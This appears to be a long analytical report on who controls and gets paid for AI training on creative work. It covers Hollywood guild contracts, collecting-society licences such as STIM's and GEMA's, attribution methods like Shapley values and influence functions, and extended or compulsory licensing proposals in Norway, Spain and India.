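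A critic of the deal could object to its length as much as to the wording of its training clause. The 2023 contract ran for about two and a half years, and this one runs until 1 May 2030. A union normally gives up the right to strike while a contract is in force, so for most of four years writers may have only a right to discuss the sales when studios sell their archives, and a better contract in 2030 would come too late for the scripts already sold.

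The guild also gave up very little to get the clause. It did not concede that studios may train on scripts, and it kept the arguments it had reserved in 2023. Notice is useful because the guild would otherwise learn of licences from the trade press, and a record of who bought scripts and for how much would support a demand for a fixed share in the next negotiation. The health money was certain, whereas nobody knew how much studios would earn from training licences. A right of consent would have interfered with the studios' control of their own property, and the guild might have had to strike again to win it.

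The trade looks reasonable for writers who depended on the health plan, but poor for anyone who wanted to decide whether a script goes into a training set. The weakest part is the exemption for affiliates and private models. A duty to report those uses would have cost the studios no money and shown the guild where most of the training on scripts was happening.

### Actors and directors

SAG-AFTRA accepted nearly the same clause a few weeks later. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers must notify the union of a paid licence to an unaffiliated company for training a public, commercial generative AI system. On request, they must discuss the licence, again including "remuneration, if any". The actors' clause applies to "performances in photography and/or soundtrack", so it clearly covers finished films and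 episodes, which the writers' clause may not. A studio that licensed finished episodes to a company training a video generator could owe notice to the actors but dispute whether it owed any to the writers.

Actors won much firmer terms on digital replicas, computer-made copies of a particular performer. A producer that uses a replica it did not create, such as one the actor already had, must pay at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals if a live performance would have earned them. For productions that start filming from July 2027, producers need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language. During a strike, producers cannot use a replica for work that requires the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for these protections unless the union approves the new owner.

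The union could get more on replicas than on training because a replica is a substitute for hiring the actor. The producer needs the actor's agreement for a specific job, and a copied face on screen is easy to recognise. Neither is usually true of a model trained on thousands of films.

Two less prominent terms in the actors' agreement come closer to restricting training. A producer may use a recorded audition only for casting, which would rule out adding audition tapes to a video model's training set. A producer might argue, though, that software for sorting auditions serves casting. Producers also may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for any purpose unrelated to the film, except security. Both rules restrict what a producer does with material it holds, whether or not it sells a licence.

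SAG-AFTRA's members approved the agreement with 91.4% in favour on a turnout of 19.3%, according to Feedbagel's *DGA board unanimously recommends members approve four-year contract with major studios*. About 18% of eligible members voted yes. They voted on the whole package, which also raised minimum pay by 3% a year, so the result is weak evidence of what actors thought of the training clause.

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) was the last of the three unions to settle. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reported that studios had agreed to meet the directors if the studios licensed material for AI training, and "to bargain about any potential compensation". It described this as consistent with the other two unions' terms. But the writers' contract promises only a discussion. A duty to bargain would be stronger, because an employer that only listened and declined could face a complaint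 of bad faith.

The directors put more emphasis on how studios use AI in making a film. In announcing the deal, DGA (2026) highlighted the director's control over AI-generated footage, a renewed promise that a person will do directors' work, and an employer-funded training programme. Members ratified the contract on 26 June by what DGA (2026) called an overwhelming margin.

### Performers in the United Kingdom

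British actors have instead threatened to refuse digital scanning on set. Their union, Equity, negotiates film and television terms with Pact, the trade body for independent producers. In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse scanning to win better AI protections. More than 99% of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of about 75%. The vote was indicative, meaning it measured support but could not legally authorise industrial action. Equity later put a deal with Pact to its members in a ballot that closed on 30 November 2026.

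Refusing a scan puts pressure on a producer who wants a detailed replica, because the actor has to be present for the scan. It is less effective against training, because a video model can learn from ordinary footage, which the producer already has from past productions. Replicas don't always require a scan either, and the American agreement's protections now extend to those that producers make from normal filming. To control training, British performers need terms on what producers may do with recordings, including those from jobs that ended years ago.

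### Newsrooms

News publishers generally own what their staff write, and many have sold AI developers access to it. On 29 May 2024 Vox Media and *The Atlantic* each announced an agreement with OpenAI. The staff unions at both companies complained that management had not consulted them. The union at Vox Media belongs to the Writers Guild of America East, which also represents television writers.

Journalists have some bargaining advantages that screenwriters lack. A developer that wants a chatbot to answer questions about today's news needs new articles, and a newsroom strike would interrupt the supply. This gives journalists more leverage over retrieval than over training, since the archive would stay available during a strike. Developers often pay publishers for both uses together, so a union seeking a share of the money may not need to show how much was for training.

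US newsroom contracts have been more effective at controlling how editors use AI. The contract at the news site Politico required management to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' jobs, and it required human oversight when AI was used to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms with two products, one of which published AI summaries of live political events. The union could prove a breach because the contract set a deadline and a standard for management's conduct. The writers' clause on training licences sets no deadline and no standard that a licence must meet.

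A 2019 French law gave press publishers a right to payment when online services reuse their articles, and entitled journalists to a fair share of that money. Publishers and staff representatives set the share by agreement. *Le Monde*, which licensed its journalism to OpenAI in March 2024, agreed to give its journalists 25% of its revenue from such deals. That is more than the Hollywood contracts guarantee, but a share of the revenue does not in itself let a reporter keep an article out of the training data.

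### Employers that record their own staff

An employer can also create training data by recording people at work. It can use recordings of calls to train a model to handle customer complaints, and recordings of screens and keystrokes to train an AI agent to process invoices. Here the employer itself wants the data, and it cannot get more unless staff keep working. These workers therefore have a better bargaining position than a screenwriter whose script has been in an archive for ten years.

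German law gives employees a formal say through works councils, which staff at most larger workplaces can elect to represent them in dealings with management. Under the Works Constitution Act, management needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has another purpose, so the rule would ordinarily cover recording screens to train a model. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

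This right depends on the employer being able to see the data. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts, and the employer could not see what they typed. An employer that collects recordings for training could not rely on the same argument.

American unions have a weaker version of this right. In a 1997 case about hidden cameras at a Colgate-Palmolive plant, the National Labor Relations Board held that the company had to bargain with the union before installing them. A union could use the same reasoning to demand bargaining over recording for AI training, but an employer can usually go ahead once negotiations reach a genuine deadlock. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most have no one to bargain for them.

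Unions can get better terms when an AI developer needs to hire their members. In October 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Ethovox, a company that planned to build a general voice model from actors' recordings. Actors would decide whether to take part before recording anything, and would receive a session fee plus a share of revenue for as long as the model used their voices. A company that can scrape existing audio does not have the same reason to accept such terms.

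### The unions' brief against fair use

The Hollywood unions have asked a court for help with the AI developers they cannot bargain with. On 29 October 2026, SAG-AFTRA, both Writers Guilds, the DGA and the American Federation of Musicians filed a brief supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. They filed as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court arguments in someone else's case. According to the Writers Guild's guidance page, the brief described the harm to members whose "scripts, programming and music" developers had used for training without consent. Most of the unions' members could not sue over a film or episode themselves.

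Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the newspaper's lawsuit in Manhattan together with about a dozen similar cases. Hendrix reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the parties asked the judge in September to decide on fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers' and record companies' associations sided with the unions. OpenAI and Microsoft had support from technology trade groups, the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Fischer wrote in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) that the case had become a proxy fight over the wider creative economy.

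The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors, writers and directors, filed another of the briefs. They said they advocated no outcome, but they argued that licences for AI training are workable, which Hendrix considered helpful to the plaintiffs. If developers can practically license scripts and films, it is harder for them to argue that they had to copy without asking. A working market would also produce the licences that the unions' contracts now require studios to report.

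In November 2025, SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds joined a brief supporting Thomson Reuters in its copyright case against ROSS Intelligence. The Third Circuit later ruled for Thomson Reuters, but the facts of the case limit how much the ruling helps screenwriters.

A ruling against OpenAI would let the studios that own the films and scripts charge developers who had been taking the material for free, but it would not give writers or actors a right to refuse training. More paid licences would mean more notices to the unions and more meetings about pay, but the studios could keep the proceeds until the unions won a share. If OpenAI wins, developers will have little reason to pay for scripts they can find online, and the notice clauses will matter mainly for unpublished archives.

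## Voluntary collective licences and how the money is divided

Songwriters and novelists usually have no employer to strike against, but they can license their work for AI training through a collecting society. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM, which represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The first buyer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* from CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. Societies in Germany, the UK and the US also offer AI licences, but they have announced far more licences than buyers.

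### STIM's licence from mandate to payment

For the first version of the licence, STIM asked songwriters and publishers individually and included only those who agreed. It started with recordings from Cora Music, its subscription music subsidiary, whose rightsholders controlled both the compositions and the recordings. Songfox could therefore get both sets of rights in one contract. STIM normally licenses only compositions, and it warns that later buyers may have to license recordings separately from record labels.

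In May 2026 STIM's members voted to widen its mandate. Since 1 June it has represented the AI rights of every affiliated creator, as it already did for radio and concerts, unless the creator withdraws them. But it still needs the creator's active approval to license each work for AI use (STIM, 2026). If a songwriter does nothing, STIM licenses none of their songs for AI use but still monitors unlicensed use on their behalf.

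Requiring approval for each work keeps the repertoire small. According to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, a songwriter needs the consent of all co-authors and of whoever owns the recording, so any one of them can keep a song out. STIM described its launch repertoire as "deliberately limited" and did not say how many works it included.

STIM's *License for AI services* allows a developer to copy the music, analyse its structure and patterns, and train one version of a model. A new version or further training requires a new licence, which gives STIM's members another chance to negotiate. The developer's customers may generate songs and release them on streaming services, but use in large advertising campaigns, films, television or radio requires a separate agreement. The developer must also label the output as AI-generated and keep it from reducing the royalty pool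 for conventional music. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money by share of plays, so every play of a generated song can leave less for other songs.

STIM wants payment for the training, for the AI service and for later uses of the songs it generates. It accepts that a song made entirely by AI has no copyright, but argues that the influence of the original works remains in the song. Copyright law gives this argument little support when a generated song borrows only a general style, but a developer that signs the contract still owes the money.

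The rates are not public. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that rightsholders would divide a licence fee based partly on the number of their works the developer uses and the size of its business. They would also receive unspecified shares of revenue from the model and its output. When the article appeared, the licence was too new for anyone to give an example of a payment.

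STIM shares the training fee equally among all licensed works, but links payment for a generated song to the works that influenced it. To identify those works, the developer must use an attribution provider that STIM has approved, such as the start-up Sureel. The developer initially submits the attribution analyses every month. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method", and where the results are unreliable, it bases payment on how the developer used the works in training.

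### Warner's purchase of Sureel

STIM's launch statement promised "neutral, third-party attribution technology". On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group, one of the three largest music companies, agreed to buy Sureel. Warner also licenses its own music to AI companies, including the song generators Suno and Udio, which it had previously sued. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reported that Sureel would remain a standalone platform serving the wider industry.

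Warner's ownership of Sureel matters if Warner's songs and other owners' songs are paid from the same pool. Suppose a developer licensed both catalogues for €1 million, divided according to Sureel's estimates. A change in method that moved one percentage point of influence to Warner would cost the other owners €10,000, and few of them could check whether the change was justified. The conflict of interest looks limited under STIM's first licence, because the repertoire came from Cora Music. It would grow if STIM used Sureel for a broad repertoire that included songs from Warner's publishing business.

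STIM can approve a different provider, but Sureel's technology has to run while the model trains. A developer that switched might therefore have to retrain, which would require another licence from STIM. Regular outside audits of Sureel's calculations would be a cheaper safeguard. Because the technology has to run during training, STIM also can't use Sureel to collect money from developers for models they have already trained without it.

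### Licences on offer and licences sold

The German society GEMA introduced its AI licence a year before STIM did. Under GEMA's *Two components*, a developer pays 30% of all net income from its AI music model or service, including subscriptions. The developer also owes a minimum royalty based on the amount of output, so it would still have to pay for a free service that generates millions of songs. The licence applies to services offered in Germany, wherever the training takes place. A second component covers later uses, such as playing a generated song in a shop, and GEMA wants rightsholders to receive at least as much from these as they would for human-made music.

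GEMA's 30% rate covers only the rights in compositions. If record labels also wanted 30% for their recordings, the developer would keep 40% of its net income. GEMA names no licensee in its presentation of the licensing model, and it has sued Suno.

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses published text in the UK, told a UK Parliament committee that existing AI deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, leaving out many other rightsholders. The CLA planned to launch an AI training licence in the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026 Publishers' Licensing Services, which represents over 4,500 publishers, was still inviting them to opt in to the first stage of the scheme, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. Developers can now ask for a licence tailored to their project through the CLA's *AI Training Licensing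 for Businesses*.

The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States sold companies annual licences for reusing published works, and in mid-2024 it added rights to use those works in a subscriber's internal AI systems, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). The added rights might let a drug company's staff analyse journal articles with an AI tool, but not let the company build a public chatbot from them. The Center also has a non-exclusive AI Systems Training Licence.

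The research organisation TNO is building GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, with two other public bodies. In July 2025 TNO announced a collective agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers. NDP is not a collecting society, but it brought the archives of more than 30 titles into a single deal. Together with material from the news agency ANP, these archives gave the model over 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025).

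| Licence | Scope | Published price | Named AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM | Training one version of a music model, and its output | None | Songfox |
| GEMA | Training music models, and later use of their songs | 30% of net income, with a minimum | None |
| CLA | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval with published text | None | None |
| Copyright Clearance Center | Internal AI use; separate licence for training | None | None |
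| GPT-NL and NDP | Training on news archives | 50% of licence revenue | GPT-NL |

The two developers in the table, a start-up and a project with a public budget of €13.5 million, each have far less income than a leading AI company. Wolters Kluwer reports that a 2025 survey of EU governments found that collecting societies' licences for AI training remained "rare". STIM's *Fredrik Tumegård & Carina Brorman* (2026), an interview with its chief executive and chair, puts the society's total rights revenue for 2025 at SEK 3.1 billion but gives no figure for AI.

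Societies have a reason to offer licences even if few developers want them. STIM's *Why should I, as a songwriter, allow my works to be included* tells members that licensing can show lawmakers a constructive way forward. A sale is better evidence of this than an enquiry form, because it shows that a developer and the owners could agree on a price.

GPT-NL's publishers agreed to receive nothing upfront and to share half of the model's licence revenue. Keller (2026), in *GPT-NL respects copyright*, warned that this may be "50% of next to nothing" if the model cannot compete. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reported that TNO had finished pretraining and started pilots with five organisations by late February 2026. The interior ministry financed three of these pilots, and the other two were at TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which helped build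 the model. In *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), TNO expected a wider release in the second half of the year.

The agreement also lets publishers withdraw their content. The team cannot retrain the model each time a publisher leaves, so a publisher that withdraws continues to receive money until a new version of the model comes out.

### What authors and publishers each receive

The CLA told the UK Parliament that it gives licence revenue to its four member societies, which then pay authors, publishers and visual artists. One of the four, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, pays writers directly, so a novelist's share doesn't pass through the publisher, who might otherwise keep it or count it against an unearned advance. The societies still have to agree on how to divide the money between writers and publishers.

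Journalists have less assurance under the GPT-NL deal because NDP represents their publishers. Keller reports that the Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, says it is unclear whether and how journalists will share in the revenue. A publisher can settle this in advance, as *Le Monde* did when it promised its journalists 25%.

In the Netherlands, publishers must tell freelancers in writing at least once a year how they used a work, what it earned and what the freelancer is due, as the journalists' union NVJ explains. Freelancers can also sue for more if their agreed fee is disproportionately low compared with those earnings. Such a claim would be difficult with an AI licence, because the publisher first has to decide how much of the income from a whole archive to attribute to one article.

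### Equal shares, length and past use

STIM divides training fees equally among works, a method that costs little to administer and is easy to check. It also rewards quantity. A composer with two hundred short jingles receives two hundred times as much as a composer with one symphony, and members gain by registering every minor variation as a separate work.

A society could instead divide the money by length. If two novels of 150,000 and 50,000 words earned €1,000 between them, the longer would get €750 and the shorter €250. This ties payment to the amount of text the developer copied, and it removes most of the reward for splitting a work into pieces. But poets would earn almost nothing, and a model may learn less from a long book than from a short one.

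Societies can also divide the money according to past use, since many already have records of broadcasts, sales or library loans. This favours established names, even though popularity with listeners need not match use in training. For example, a developer may have used a famous song and an obscure one once each.

Collecting societies have long used rough methods to divide royalties, such as samples, proxies and negotiated rules. The CLA, for example, pools revenue because it cannot trace who owns every extract its customers copy. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for AI music likewise only has to be fit for its purpose. An attribution method therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it should at least be fairer than equal shares to justify its cost.

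### The Shapley value

Economists have a precise definition of a fair share for people or things that create value together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. To find a song's Shapley value, add the songs to the training set one at a time, record how much value each song adds when it arrives, and average these amounts over every possible order. For song *i* among *n* songs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

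Here *S* is a group of songs that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of songs in it, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group. The sum runs over every such group. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

Suppose a service trains a model on three songs. A and B are nearly identical ballads, and C is a dance track. A model trained on either ballad alone earns €60, and adding the other ballad earns nothing more. C always adds €40, so all three songs together earn €100.

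| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | €60 | €0 | €40 |
| A, C, B | €60 | €0 | €40 |
| B, A, C | €0 | €60 | €40 |
| B, C, A | €0 | €60 | €40 |
| C, A, B | €60 | €0 | €40 |
| C, B, A | €0 | €60 | €40 |
| Average | €30 | €30 | €40 |

The ballads split the €60 that either could have earned alone. Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable songs earn the same, and a song that never adds anything earns nothing. These properties make it attractive for royalties, but owners can still gain by registering near-duplicates, though they would gain even more under equal division. If A's owner registered a third near-identical ballad, each ballad would get €20, and that owner would collect €40 instead of €30.

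An exact calculation would require training a separate model on every possible group of songs. Three songs form seven groups, twenty form more than a million, and three hundred form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. A society could test a random sample of the orders in which songs can be added, or treat each publisher's catalogue as one unit. Ten catalogues would still require 1,023 training runs, and the society would need another rule to divide the money within each catalogue.

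### Influence functions and their accuracy

Influence functions avoid the retraining. They start from one finished model and estimate how its behaviour would change if a particular work counted slightly less in training. Removing one work from *n* works changes the model's error on a chosen output by approximately:

(1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(work)

*L* measures the model's error. Each gradient, ∇L, shows how that error would change with small changes in the model's internal numbers. The matrix *H* describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as those numbers change. For a model with a billion internal numbers, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The work had a large influence on the output if removing it would make the model much worse at producing that output.

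An influence function also differs from the Shapley value because it estimates the effect of removing one work while keeping the others. In the example above, the service would lose no revenue if it removed only A or only B, because the other ballad could take its place. Even a perfect estimate of these effects would give all the credit to C and none to the two ballads, although together they bring in €60.

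Researchers test the estimates by retraining smaller models without selected examples and comparing the predicted change with the real one. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) tested them on several language-model tasks, such as finding the training examples responsible for harmful behaviour, and reported consistently poor results in most settings. This was partly because changes in a model's internal numbers did not reliably predict changes in its behaviour.

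Better estimates are possible, but they take more computation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) described a method called MAGIC that closely predicted the effects of removing training data, whereas earlier methods' predictions were often only weakly related to the actual effects. MAGIC has to trace each chosen output back through the whole training process, which is practical for a study of a few outputs but not for millions of songs a month.

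Sureel uses a proprietary method, so these results do not show how accurate it is. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Sureel's patent describes "static attribution vectors" learned during training and used to estimate each work's percentage of influence. STIM could test the method by having a developer retrain a small model without some licensed songs and checking whether Sureel had predicted the difference. Until somebody publishes such a test, dividing the training fee equally is the safer choice, which is crude but lets members see exactly why they received what they did.

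### What one songwriter would receive

An AI music service with net income of €10 million would pay €3 million at GEMA's published rate of 30%. If the society kept 15% for its costs, it would have €2.55 million to distribute. If it shared that equally among 100,000 licensed songs, as STIM does with training fees, each song would earn €25.50. If the publisher took 40%, two co-writers would split the remaining €15.30 and receive €7.65 each for the year.

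A songwriter with fifty such songs would get €382.50. If the service had net income of €1 billion and the repertoire and rate stayed the same, the songwriter would get €38,250.

Dividing the money by influence would make members' payments differ much more. If the attribution provider credited one song with 1% of all influence, that song would earn €25,500 of the original €2.55 million and each co-writer would get €7,650, leaving slightly less for the other 99,999 songs. Members therefore have a strong reason to care about attribution errors, even when the average payment is small.

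### The problem of incomplete repertoires

A developer usually buys a licence to avoid being sued, but a licence that covers only works whose owners have opted in removes only part of that risk. If a dataset contains 100,000 protected songs and the licence covers 60,000 of them, the owners of the other 40,000 can still bring claims. The gap is wider for language models, whose pretraining data includes huge numbers of web pages by people who belong to no collecting society. Wolters Kluwer calls voluntary collective licensing useful but insufficient for this market.

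European developers may also pay for permission they do not need, because the text and data mining exception covers many works whose owners have not opted out. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026) asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when they extend licences to uses that copyright exceptions allow. A 2014 directive requires collecting societies to negotiate in good faith and to base their prices on reasonable criteria. Charging for uses that need no licence could conflict with those duties, though the limits of the exception remain uncertain.

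The societies' strongest practical reply is that a developer can limit its training data to work it has licensed. This approach suits a small music model better than a general chatbot, and fine-tuning better than pretraining. GPT-NL tried it with a whole language model, using no data from the open web. Keller thinks this policy contributed to the model's weak test results, but acknowledges that his comparison with another model cannot prove it.

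The CLA offers developers an indemnity against infringement claims by third parties. This is useful if a publisher licenses a book and its author later says the publisher had no right to. The indemnity probably does not cover millions of books that no member has put into the scheme.

STIM has responded to criticism that its repertoire is incomplete by describing the small repertoire as a trial. Its new mandate makes expansion easier, but members still have to approve each work. This requirement gives members more control but reduces the coverage STIM can offer developers. That conflicts somewhat with the Nordic Collective Management Organisations' *Position on licensing of generative AI* (2025), in which STIM and its Nordic counterparts promised developers broad coverage through one agreement.

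The Nordic societies also proposed a presumption of use. If an AI company did not fully disclose its training data, the law would presume that it had used copyrighted music, and the company would have to prove otherwise. The presumption would make refusing a licence riskier for developers, but a voluntary contract cannot impose it on a company that does not sign.

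## Extended and compulsory licences set by law

Legislators can fill the gaps in a collecting society's repertoire in three ways, each giving the individual owner less say than the one before.

Under extended collective licensing, a society negotiates a licence for its members, and the law extends it to similar works by non-members unless they opt out. Under mandatory collective management, owners can use their right only through a society. An individual owner can't refuse a developer, but the society can refuse for all of them. Under a compulsory licence, the law grants permission in return for payment, and neither the owner nor the society can refuse.

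| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who receives money | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Each owner, by not joining, and the society | Members whose works it includes | Partial |
| Extended collective licence | Each owner, by opting out, and the society | Members, and non-members the society can find | Nearly complete if few opt out |
| Mandatory collective management | Only the society | All owners the society can find | Everything in the category, or nothing if the society refuses |
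| Compulsory licence | Nobody | All owners the law entitles, sometimes only after registration | Everything the law includes |

### Norway's licence for newspapers

The Nordic countries introduced extended licences for broadcasting in the early 1960s because broadcasters could not trace every author in advance. Kopinor, a Norwegian society for published works, now uses one for the Bookshelf, an online service of the National Library of Norway. According to Kopinor's *National Library*, anyone with a Norwegian internet address can use the service to read digitised Norwegian books published up to 2005.

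On 19 December 2025 Kopinor and the library signed a similar deal for language models, which Kopinor calls the first of its kind internationally. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) lets the library train Norwegian models on the text of newspapers that are more than a year old. The library pays NOK 45 million (about €4 million) a year, adjusted for inflation. Kopinor signed for publishers' associations and creators' organisations, including the journalists' union, but the agreement does not set the journalists' share. The licence extends to non-members only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this use.

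Owners can withdraw their works at any time, but withdrawal affects only future training. Models the library has already released stay available even if either side ends the agreement. The library also required that the remaining collection be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If too many newspapers left, the library could end the agreement or renegotiate the fee, which would put everyone's payment at risk. A single local paper can leave with little effect on the others.

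The publishers won some control over how people use the models. The library cannot pass the training texts to third parties or train specialised models to deliver news services. The National Library of Norway (2026) releases its models under a licence that forbids users to recreate training material intentionally. Users also need a separate agreement with the copyright holders to offer a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers. A single newspaper would struggle to get such terms from a large AI company. But the library is a public institution with a mandate to protect Norwegian culture, so its agreement is weak evidence of what a commercial developer would accept.

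Kopinor must also cover most claims that other owners bring against the library over uses the agreement permits. If Norway's law on extended licences turns out not to cover the training, Kopinor and the library will share the cost of outsiders' claims equally.

### Spain's draft decree

Spain tried to create an extended licence for AI developers. The government presented a draft decree on 19 November 2024 (Bustamante, 2025, *Draft royal decree regulating the granting of extended collective licences*). The draft relied on Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows extended licences where asking each owner would be too burdensome to be realistic. Once the Ministry of Culture had certified a society as sufficiently representative, the society could have licensed copying for general-purpose AI models, including the copying of non-members' works.

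The Spanish government expected many rights owners to opt out of the text and data mining exception and saw this as an obstacle to AI development. It assumed that many of them would still agree to training if they were paid, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL*.

If a novelist opts out of the exception, free use of the novel must stop, but an extended licence then makes it available for a fee. An author who wants no training at all has to opt out a second time, from the licence. In *EWC supports its Spanish members against abusive AI training*, the European Writers' Council objected to this double opt-out and cited a survey in which authors said they did not want to license their works for AI training.

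The draft decree also applied the licence to all works, including those that developers could already use for free. National law cannot override an exception in EU law, so Wolters Kluwer argues that a national extended licence can work only where the owner has validly opted out of the exception. Such a licence also applies only in the country that creates it, so a developer working across the EU could need many of them. The developer might also pay twice for works it had already licensed directly from a publisher.

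The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out of the licence. It did not explain how they could do this with a model that had already been trained on the work. Norway's agreement avoids the problem by applying withdrawals only to future training. This is practical for the library but gives less control to an owner who learns of the licence late.

The Spanish consultation ended on 10 December 2024, and the ministry withdrew the draft in early 2025. The International Publishers Association's *Madrid withdraws the royal decree on AI licenses* attributes the withdrawal to a lack of consensus in the cultural sector, where authors' and artists' organisations had campaigned under the slogan "Not like this". The ministry promised talks with the sector instead.

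### Mandatory collective management

Under EU law, copyright owners can generally allow or refuse cable retransmission of a broadcast only through a collecting society, so a cable operator doesn't have to negotiate with every screenwriter and composer whose work appears in a programme. Scholars have suggested mandatory collective licensing for AI training too.

This would give creators the power to refuse as a group, which competition law otherwise makes risky. A society that managed the training rights in every Spanish novel could withhold them all until a developer met its price, though its duty under EU law to negotiate in good faith would limit how long it could hold out. Novelists would also be bound by the society's decision. They could not keep a book out if the society agreed to a licence, even if they objected to AI on principle, or sell the rights themselves if it refused.

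### India's compulsory licence

In April 2025 the Indian government department that oversees copyright appointed a committee to study AI training. The committee's working paper of 8 December 2025 (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*) rejected a free exception for commercial text and data mining. It proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties. Owners would not be able to opt out (Open Future, *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”*, 2025).

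A new central body made up of collecting societies would collect the royalties. Developers would owe a share of their global gross revenue once they commercialised a model, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Charging on global revenue would make it harder for developers to avoid the royalty by training abroad. The proposal also includes retrospective royalties, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, so developers could owe money for models they had already trained.

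Creators who do not belong to a society would have to register their works to receive anything, so a songwriter who never heard of the scheme could have every song used in training and earn nothing. Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, expects only large music labels and publishers to gain financially, and notes that the committee did not estimate revenues or how they would be divided. A simple calculation supports his concern. If royalties of $100 million were shared equally among 10 million registered works, each would earn $10. A label with 500,000 recordings would receive $5 million, and a novelist with five books would receive $50.

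Scaria also objects that the government would be imposing a licence for something that may already be legal. A radio station that plays a song without permission clearly infringes copyright, so a compulsory broadcasting licence replaces a right that the owner has. Indian law is unsettled on whether AI training infringes copyright, and if it does not, he thinks the royalty is better described as a tax on AI developers. The first Indian decision on the question came from the Delhi High Court in a case between the news agency ANI and OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) called it a narrow escape for OpenAI. But Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) points out that the order is only interim, so a final ruling could still strengthen or weaken the case for a compulsory licence.

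Owners would keep some control because the licence would cover only works accessed lawfully. A studio could presumably still withhold its unpublished scripts, because the licence would permit copying without obliging anyone to hand over files. How the condition applies to works behind a paywall is less clear. Scaria gives the example of a subscriber to a law journal database whose terms allow only personal reading. The working paper does not make clear whether training on those articles would count as lawful access, even if the database sold a separate, more expensive licence for AI.

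India's compulsory licence remains a proposal. CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy* reports that the government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026. The committee had planned to publish a second paper, on the authorship of AI output, by February, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the paper was still not ready.

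### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets a country permit copying without the author's consent only if the law passes a three-step test. The copying must be confined to "certain special cases", must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

The test applies only if training involves copying in the convention's sense. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) notes that the convention leaves unclear whether temporary copies count, although EU law expressly covers them. This probably matters little in practice, because developers usually also store the works in a dataset.

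A 2026 article in the *European Intellectual Property Review*, summarised by Wolters Kluwer, applies the three-step test to compulsory licences for AI training. At the first step, a licence covering virtually any work that could go into a dataset may be too broad to count as a special case. A World Trade Organization panel, interpreting the same words in a trade treaty, required exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow. However, exceptions for private copying also affect huge numbers of works and still pass. The most important factor is how precisely the law defines the permitted use. India's proposal precisely defines its purpose as AI training but covers almost every kind of work.

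The second step depends on whether the licence covers only copying for training or also the publication of the model's output. If it covers only copying, the article considers a conflict with normal exploitation less likely, because the training income from any one work in a vast dataset is too small to be of "considerable economic or practical importance" to its owner. This reasoning fits pretraining better than fine-tuning. If a developer would pay $20 million for 2,000 screenplays, each is worth $10,000, which is hard to dismiss as trivial. The argument also weakens as collecting societies and publishers sell more training licences, since selling them may then become part of a work's normal exploitation.

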